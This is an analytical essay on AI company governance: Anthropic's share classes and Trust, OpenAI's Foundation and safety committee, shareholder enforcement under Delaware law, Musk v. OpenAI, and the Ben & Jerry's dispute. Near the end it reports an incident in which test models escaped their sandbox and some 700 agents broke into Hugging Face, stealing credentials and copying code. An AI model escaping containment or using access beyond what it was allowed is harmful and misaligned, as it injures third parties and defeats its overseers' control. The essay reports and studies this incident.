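Anthropic priced its IPO at $83 a share on 18 November 2026 (AP, *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share*, 2026) and raised a record $81.3 billion (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) summarises the final prospectus, which kept the main voting terms of the S-1. Anthropic has five classes of common stock.

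| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on | Share of profits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | The public, founders and other investors | General matters, with 49.9 percent of the vote between them | Yes |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders (one share) | General matters, with 50.1 percent of the vote | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | Electing and removing a majority of the board | No |
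| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | Nothing, except where the law requires a vote | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | No |

(The letter N is a trap for anyone comparing the two companies. At OpenAI, Class N shares carry control of the board. At Anthropic, they carry almost no votes.)

The general vote elects the three directors whom the Trust does not choose, so the founders decide those seats if most of them agree. If most of them can't agree, their share of the vote is divided in the same proportions as the Class A holders' votes. Issuing more stock cannot dilute the founders' share. Unlike the Trust's share, which has no expiry date, it ends once fewer than three of the seven founders have been left at the company for a period of 90 days. Class A holders would then control the general vote for the first time.

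Lund and Pollman expected shareholders to weaken a social purpose because they hold the votes. Anthropic has kept most votes away from outside investors. After the offering, Amazon owned 14.6 percent of the company and Google 13.4 percent, before a small dilution, but neither can vote on general matters. Public shareholders can vote but cannot outvote the founders. Anthropic still faces pressure from capital markets. Zinner puts its long-term commitments at roughly $900 billion, nearly all of it for computing and infrastructure, so the company has to satisfy its customers and financiers regardless of who holds the votes.

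### Who can override the Trust

Anthropic has always had a way to bypass the trustees. In the 2023 design, the trustees could agree to changes to the Trust with the stockholders or, until the Trust gained its board majority, with the directors. A large enough supermajority of stockholders could also change it without the trustees' consent. Morley and colleagues call this a "failsafe" and say the required supermajority would grow as the technology became more powerful.

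An earlier version of Anthropic's charter specified the votes needed for an override. AI Lab Watch's *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* quotes two routes. The first required several separate votes, including 75 percent of the voting power of most of the preferred stock (the class that investors in private companies usually hold). The second required 85 percent of all general voting power, excluding the Trust's shares. Anthropic has since replaced that charter, so the current thresholds may differ.

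By September 2026 the failsafe was no longer in the charter. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, loops (2026) found that the amended text let stockholders convert the Trust's share into ordinary stock only with the Trust's consent. loops inferred that any power to dissolve the Trust must be in the trust agreement, which was then secret. Fortune had reported in June that a supermajority of investors could still end the Trust. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, reported that Anthropic published the trust agreement in October as an exhibit to the S-1, along with the founders' agreement.

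Mowshowitz concludes that under the new terms, the founders can overrule the Trust if the employees join them. This seems to be the purpose of the Class E shares. OpenAI's staff had to threaten to leave in 2023 to overcome the board, whereas Anthropic's have a formal vote, which they lose if they join a competitor. The vote is a check on the founders, who would need their colleagues' support. But Anthropic's employees mostly work for the founders and may share their view of any dispute with the trustees.

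Under the usual rule for amending a charter, changing the public benefit clause would require approval from both the board, whose majority the Trust elects, and the stockholders, whose vote the founders control. Neither the Trust nor the founders could then rewrite the clause alone, unless the founders and employees had first overruled the Trust. Outside investors could not force a change or block one that the founders supported.

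### Google DeepMind and xAI

Google DeepMind also says it wants AI to benefit humanity, but that goal is not in the charter of its parent company, Alphabet. Alphabet's *Certificate of Incorporation* (2022) is that of an ordinary Delaware business corporation. In Pollman's terms, DeepMind has a mission statement, which Alphabet's managers can revise without asking shareholders.

Elon Musk's xAI reportedly started in 2023 as a Nevada benefit corporation and gave up that status the following year. The steps needed to amend a charter offer little protection when the same people control the board and the shareholder vote, so the separate powers of OpenAI's Foundation and Anthropic's Trust matter more than the companies' status as public benefit corporations.

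### How far this resembles the old bargain

Pollman has not applied her history to these companies, but it helps explain their charters. Benefiting humanity is about as open-ended as the Rockefeller Foundation's purpose of 1913. A court could tell whether a turnpike company was running its road, but it would have much more trouble deciding whether releasing a particular model benefits humanity, since people on both sides would say they were serving the mission. Any precision in these charters must come from their other provisions, such as OpenAI's safety clause and the rules on electing directors.

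The Dutch East India Company's charter similarly combined a vague public purpose with exact rules about seats. It left Amsterdam one seat short of a majority, which kept it from outvoting the other towns, and those towns had their own interests to defend. Anthropic's founders control three of seven seats, also one short of a majority, but this will restrain them only if the Trust's directors are willing to disagree with them.

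OpenAI's agreement with California looks even more like special chartering, because the company asked officials for permission, they negotiated terms for it alone, and the document opens with the public justification. Its recitals say OpenAI is "committed to creating jobs, economic stimulus, and problem-solving that Californians need". OpenAI's senior managers must be available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter, much as Dutch fleet commanders had to report to the States General when they came home.

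OpenAI's bargain with the attorneys general differs from the early charter bargain in what the state offered. Every company that wanted a charter had to accept the early bargain, and the charter often came with a monopoly or other privileges. OpenAI could have formed a PBC by filing a charter like anyone else, but it needed the attorneys general not to object to its plans for a charity's assets. Their leverage came from their duty to supervise charities, which covered OpenAI because it started as one. Anthropic was never a charity, so no official could demand similar terms from it.

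The agreement between OpenAI and the California Attorney General is also less public than a legislature's act. The two parties can end it by mutual written consent, with no vote by anyone else. A critic interviewed by Fortune would not be surprised if OpenAI asked the attorneys general to modify the terms should its structure get in the way of a share offering. Because important terms are in contracts and resolutions, an investor or employee who reads only OpenAI's charter won't learn how the safety committee's powers work. The early charters Pollman describes told newcomers what kind of enterprise they were joining, which OpenAI's charter does only in part.

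## Who can enforce an AI company's mission?

Suppose the board of an AI company releases a new model despite written warnings from its safety staff that the model is dangerous. At OpenAI, the Foundation could stop the release, and an attorney general could take the Foundation to court if it failed to act. At Anthropic, the Trust could replace most of the directors but could not stop the release. Shareholders of either company could sue but would probably lose. Both companies promise to benefit humanity, but that promise does not give members of the public the right to sue.

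### What shareholders could do

The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter lets only shareholders sue to enforce the board's duty to balance profit, the public benefit and the interests of people the company affects. Those suing must together own at least 2 percent of the shares. If the company is listed on a national exchange, they need only 2 percent or $2 million worth of shares, whichever is less.

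OpenAI is still private, so a lawsuit would require a 2 percent stake. By Not For Private Gain's figures, the Foundation's 26 percent was worth about $130 billion at the restructuring, which values the whole company at $500 billion and a 2 percent stake at $10 billion. The stake is probably worth more now, since the Foundation's holding had risen to nearly $200 billion by September 2026. Anthropic is listed, so the threshold is $2 million, or about 24,100 shares at its offering price of $83. OpenAI's threshold will also fall to $2 million if it goes public. A share offering therefore adds to the pressure for profit, but it also lets a modest advocacy group buy enough shares to sue. The group would have to own those shares before the board made the decision being challenged, as Delaware requires of anyone who sues on a company's behalf.

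Winning a lawsuit would be much harder. Directors satisfy their duties if a balancing decision is informed, disinterested and not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". The staff's written warnings might help the board, because directors who read them before voting could show that they were informed. Owning shares that are likely to rise on the release does not by itself give a director a conflict of interest. Unless the charter provides otherwise, a director without a conflict who fails to balance properly does not breach the duty of loyalty for the purpose of damages, so the charter can exempt that director from paying them.

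OpenAI's safety clause may give its shareholders a better claim. On safety and security issues, its directors may consider only the mission, so they have nothing to balance it against. A shareholder with evidence that the board released the model for revenue could argue that the directors violated the charter, and that neither the 2 percent threshold nor the lenient standard applies. This is an inference from the clause's wording, but *SEPTA v. Volgenau* (2012) gives it some support. Widener Law's blog explains that a Delaware court in that case let a shareholder pursue directors for approving a merger that allegedly violated the company's charter.

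However, the court would not let the shareholder undo the merger, because of what remains of the ultra vires doctrine. Under Section 124 of Delaware's corporation law, reproduced in FindLaw's *Effect of lack of corporate capacity or power; ultra vires*, an act is not invalid merely because the corporation lacked the power to do it. A shareholder can still ask a court to stop the act, the company can recover its losses from the directors responsible, and the attorney general can sue to stop unauthorized business or dissolve the company. The shareholder in *Volgenau* had not asked for an injunction. Someone worried about an AI model would have to ask for one quickly, although a court could presumably still order a company to withdraw a model it runs on its own servers.

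The bigger difficulty would be showing that the company lacked the power to release the model, because an AI company that releases a reckless model is still developing AI. By contrast, a turnpike company that opened a bank had plainly gone outside its chartered purpose.

Where a safety statute applies, the duty of good faith could be more useful. Not For Private Gain (2026) says that OpenAI faces penalties under SB 53, California's AI safety law, if it fails to comply with its own Frontier Governance Framework, a safety policy it published in May 2026. Directors who knew the framework ruled out the release would be knowingly breaking the law by approving it, which Delaware directors may not do even for profit. The protections in the PBC statute cover only failures of balancing, so they should not help the directors, and the staff's warnings would be evidence against the board. This argument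 is an inference from the statutes and Pollman's account of good faith, and no source cited here reports a court applying the duty this way.

This route also depends on what the company has promised, because directors have fewer legal obligations to breach when the company's framework promises less. Not For Private Gain calls the new framework a watered-down version of OpenAI's older Preparedness Framework. The new one drops OpenAI's commitment to stop developing a model once it reached critical capabilities in fields such as hacking.

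### What the Foundation, the Trust and the states could do

OpenAI's Foundation can halt the release through its Safety and Security Committee and remove the directors who voted for it, all without going to court. The Foundation also owns enough shares to sue, but most of its directors sit on the company's board too and would be defendants in the suit.

Anthropic's trustees can replace the directors they elected, but that might come too late for the model in question. If the trustees did nothing, few people could make them act. Under the arrangements Anthropic's lawyers described in 2023, the company could sue to enforce the Trust, and so could groups of stockholders who had held enough stock for long enough. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, the *Harvard Law Review*'s 2025 chapter on OpenAI and Anthropic, finds this curious because stockholders might sue trustees who cost them money,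 but presumably not trustees who permit "unsafe but profitable strategies".

The attorneys general of California and Delaware can hold OpenAI's Foundation to its charitable duties. According to Not For Private Gain, they could intervene if the Foundation kept directors who undermined the mission, or if its safety committee allowed the release of a dangerous model for commercial reasons. They can also enforce the concessions OpenAI made in 2025, when Delaware's attorney general, Kathleen Jennings, said her office was willing to go to court.

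No official has comparable authority over Anthropic, because it was never a charity. Under section 124, Delaware could ask a court to stop the company from conducting unauthorized business, and states can enforce their safety statutes. But neither power lets officials supervise whether Anthropic's directors serve its public benefit.

Members of the public have the least recourse. Under the public benefit corporation statute, directors owe no duty to anyone because of that person's interest in the public benefit. At a nonprofit, usually only the directors and the attorney general can sue over breaches of duty. A person injured by a company's model might sue over the injury, but not over the mission. Donors to OpenAI's nonprofit can argue that their gifts came with conditions, as one donor has done.

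### *Musk v. OpenAI*

Elon Musk co-founded OpenAI and gave it $38 million in its first years. In 2024 he sued the company and two other co-founders, Altman and Greg Brockman, claiming they had breached a charitable trust and unjustly enriched themselves by turning the nonprofit into a business. He also accused Microsoft of aiding the breach. According to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*, he wanted hundreds of billions of dollars in damages, Altman's removal from the board and an end to OpenAI's for-profit status.

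On 18 May 2026, after three weeks of testimony, a jury in Oakland found that Elon Musk had sued OpenAI too late (Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026)). The cut-off dates ranged from August 2021 to August 2022, depending on the claim. The verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it and dismissed the claims (OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026)). She had earlier refused to end the case as untimely. The Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* explains that Musk's version of events put his claims within the three-year limit for breach of charitable trust.

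The verdict form covered only timing, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a calendar technicality* (2026). The jury did not decide whether Musk's gifts came with conditions, which OpenAI denied, or whether OpenAI had broken any. OpenAI's lawyer William Savitt nonetheless said the jury had found that Musk's stories were "stories, not facts". Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, though the judge suggested he might struggle there. A news search in early December 2026 found no ruling on an appeal.

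Time limits for suing are a particular problem when a company moves away from its mission gradually. OpenAI moved away from its original nonprofit form in steps between 2019 and 2025. A donor who sued at the first step would have had little harm to show, but waiting until the harm was obvious risked missing the deadline.

A donor's lawsuit brought out some of the best public evidence that OpenAI's safety committee uses its powers. Zico Kolter, the committee's chair, testified at the trial that it had twice formally asked OpenAI to delay models, that nobody had pushed back, and that its requests for more data had caused other delays.

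### OpenAI's first year under the agreements

In November 2025, Not For Private Gain called the restructuring a substantial improvement on OpenAI's original proposal, but still contrary to OpenAI's mission. The group listed signs to watch for over the next year, including staff for the safety committee, an independent chief executive for the nonprofit, and a new director with relevant expertise who would serve only on the nonprofit's board. By September 2026, the group had seen no public evidence of any of them. OpenAI had added two directors, David Vélez and Robin Vince, but each sat on the company's board as well as the nonprofit's, and each ran a company that OpenAI profiled on its website as a customer. OpenAI still had until late October to name a second director who served only the nonprofit.

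The September assessment also examined an incident that resembles the hypothetical. In July, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped their isolated environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About 700 AI agents took part in the attack, stealing credentials and copying private code. OpenAI's staff had linked suspicious activity to the tests on 27 June but advised that stopping them "was not required". After agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, OpenAI patched it and resumed testing three days later.

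OpenAI has since said that the safety committee will oversee its investigation. In August it promised new safeguards and an updated Preparedness Framework, and said it would slow training in the meantime. It is not publicly known whether the committee had heard about the earlier warning signs.

The advocacy group Not For Private Gain, working from public information, rates OpenAI "potentially noncompliant" with its safety clause. But a security failure does not prove that directors put money ahead of the mission, and outsiders have little means of checking whether they did. The documents that define the committee's powers are unpublished, and OpenAI's meetings with the attorneys general are private. SB 53 might not support a suit in this kind of case either, because the Frontier Governance Framework mostly covers models that OpenAI has released, not ones it is still testing.

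### The dispute over mission guardians

Because courts offer little help in enforcing the mission, enforcement depends largely on the people these structures put in charge of it. Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, call them "self-appointed mission guardians" because they choose their own successors and can override investors. Critics disagree about whether guardians do too little or too much, and both sides cite Altman's dismissal.

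OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Altman on 17 November 2023, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Microsoft, which held 49 percent of the operating company, learned of the decision only moments before. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told the directors that it could not be their duty to let the company die. One of them answered that the company's destruction "could be consistent with the board's mission". Microsoft then offered jobs to Altman and his colleagues, and 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow him unless the board resigned. Ilya Sutskever, a director who had helped remove Altman, also signed it. Altman got his job back, and all but one of the original directors left.

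*Amoral Drift* treats the episode as a sign of the board's weakness. OpenAI had protected its board from shareholders, but not from "superstakeholders", essential employees and suppliers who also held equity. The employees had a lot of money at stake. A share sale that closed in February 2024 valued OpenAI at $80 billion, up from $29 billion the year before.

In *Public Good or Private Gain?*, Lévesque (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about the leading AI companies in general. She thinks they resolve any tension "in favor of financial interest", and she points to their need for capital. Anthropic, for example, had an operating loss of $1.26 billion on revenue of $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026.

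Fried and Reiter accept that guardians may give in to money. They argue that guardians can also harm investors and defeat their own mission at the same time, which they call "double trouble". They draw most of their evidence from an ice cream company, but they also apply the argument to OpenAI. In their account, the 2023 board nearly wiped out OpenAI and its investors without improving safety, because Altman returned and the most safety-minded researchers eventually left to start possible competitors.

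When Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed to leave the social mission to a board it did not control. Nine of the eleven directors chose their own successors. Unilever filled the other two seats, appointed the chief executive and ran the finances and operations. Pollman cited Ben & Jerry's charter as an example of a social mission that had survived a takeover, but the arrangement broke down publicly in 2021, the year her article appeared.

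Ben & Jerry's board and Unilever had settled their disputes in private for two decades. By the board's account, its objections stopped Unilever from closing a Vermont factory in 2008. In July 2021 the board, chaired by Anuradha Mittal, decided not to renew the licence of Avi Zinger, who made and sold the ice cream in Israel and in territories beyond its 1967 borders. The chief executive added a line to the announcement promising that Ben & Jerry's would stay in Israel, and the board publicly disowned it.

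At least six American states ordered their pension funds to sell Unilever's securities. Zinger sued, and in June 2022 Unilever settled by giving him permanent rights to the business in Israel and the territories, under Hebrew and Arabic brand names, even though the board had wanted to end those sales.

The board then sued Unilever. They settled that December, and Unilever agreed, among other things, to pay $5 million to human rights and humanitarian groups that Mittal would choose, subject to Unilever's reasonable consent. Unilever rejected her choices, and an arbitrator found its first refusal reasonable. The board sued again in November 2024, claiming that Unilever was blocking both the donations and the board's public statements.

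In December 2025 Unilever spun off its ice cream brands as The Magnum Ice Cream Company. The new owner imposed a nine-year term limit that removed Mittal and two other directors, and the remaining independent directors resigned rather than sign its code of conduct. In early 2026 the former directors sought permission to challenge these changes in court.

The case is better evidence of harm to the mission than of harm to investors. Fried and Reiter cite a fall of almost $10 billion in Unilever's market value, but they acknowledge that the company released disappointing results at about the same time. Fried also discloses serving as an expert witness in a private arbitration linked to one of the paper's disputes. OpenAI's investors faced a real but brief danger, as the company's valuation three months later shows. The owner of Ben & Jerry's removed the company's guardians by changing the bylaws,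 which fits the opposite theory just as well.

The charter's wording did not settle the argument. Ben & Jerry's mission was "progressive" but also "nonpartisan", and it included eliminating injustice in "international communities". Fried and Reiter think taking a side in the Israeli–Palestinian conflict fell outside this mission, while the directors thought the mission required it. A mission to benefit all of humanity leaves at least as much room for disagreement.

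Guardians have defenders. One of the directors who dismissed Altman said the aim was to make OpenAI "more able to achieve its mission". The Collective Intelligence Project's *Shared Code* calls Anthropic's Trust "a promising early step", though it warns that experts disagree about what the public interest requires. Even Fried and Reiter think guardians inside AI companies could benefit society. They think a failsafe like the one in Anthropic's original design lowers the risk of double trouble but makes guardians more likely to do too little. The two delays Kolter described are probably the best reply to both sets of critics. His committee used its power without giving way or wrecking the company, although nobody outside OpenAI knows how much was at stake.

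Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, proposes in Fortune that courts review how AI companies make safety decisions, much as they already review how boards sell companies. He would prefer this to depending on anyone's good judgment. A company would have to set its safety policies with documented expert input, make senior officers responsible for them and audit its own compliance. A board that overrode its staff's written warnings would have to show its reasons.

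Anthropic recently showed that a company can put caution first without a court's involvement. On 30 November 2026, less than two weeks after Anthropic priced its IPO, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that it would delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. The delay is evidence that financial interests don't always prevail. But Amodei said no incident had prompted it, and nothing in the charter or the PBC statute clearly required it. The statute gives directors strong protection against investors who object to such a delay, but it would have protected them in much the same way if they had gone ahead with pretraining.
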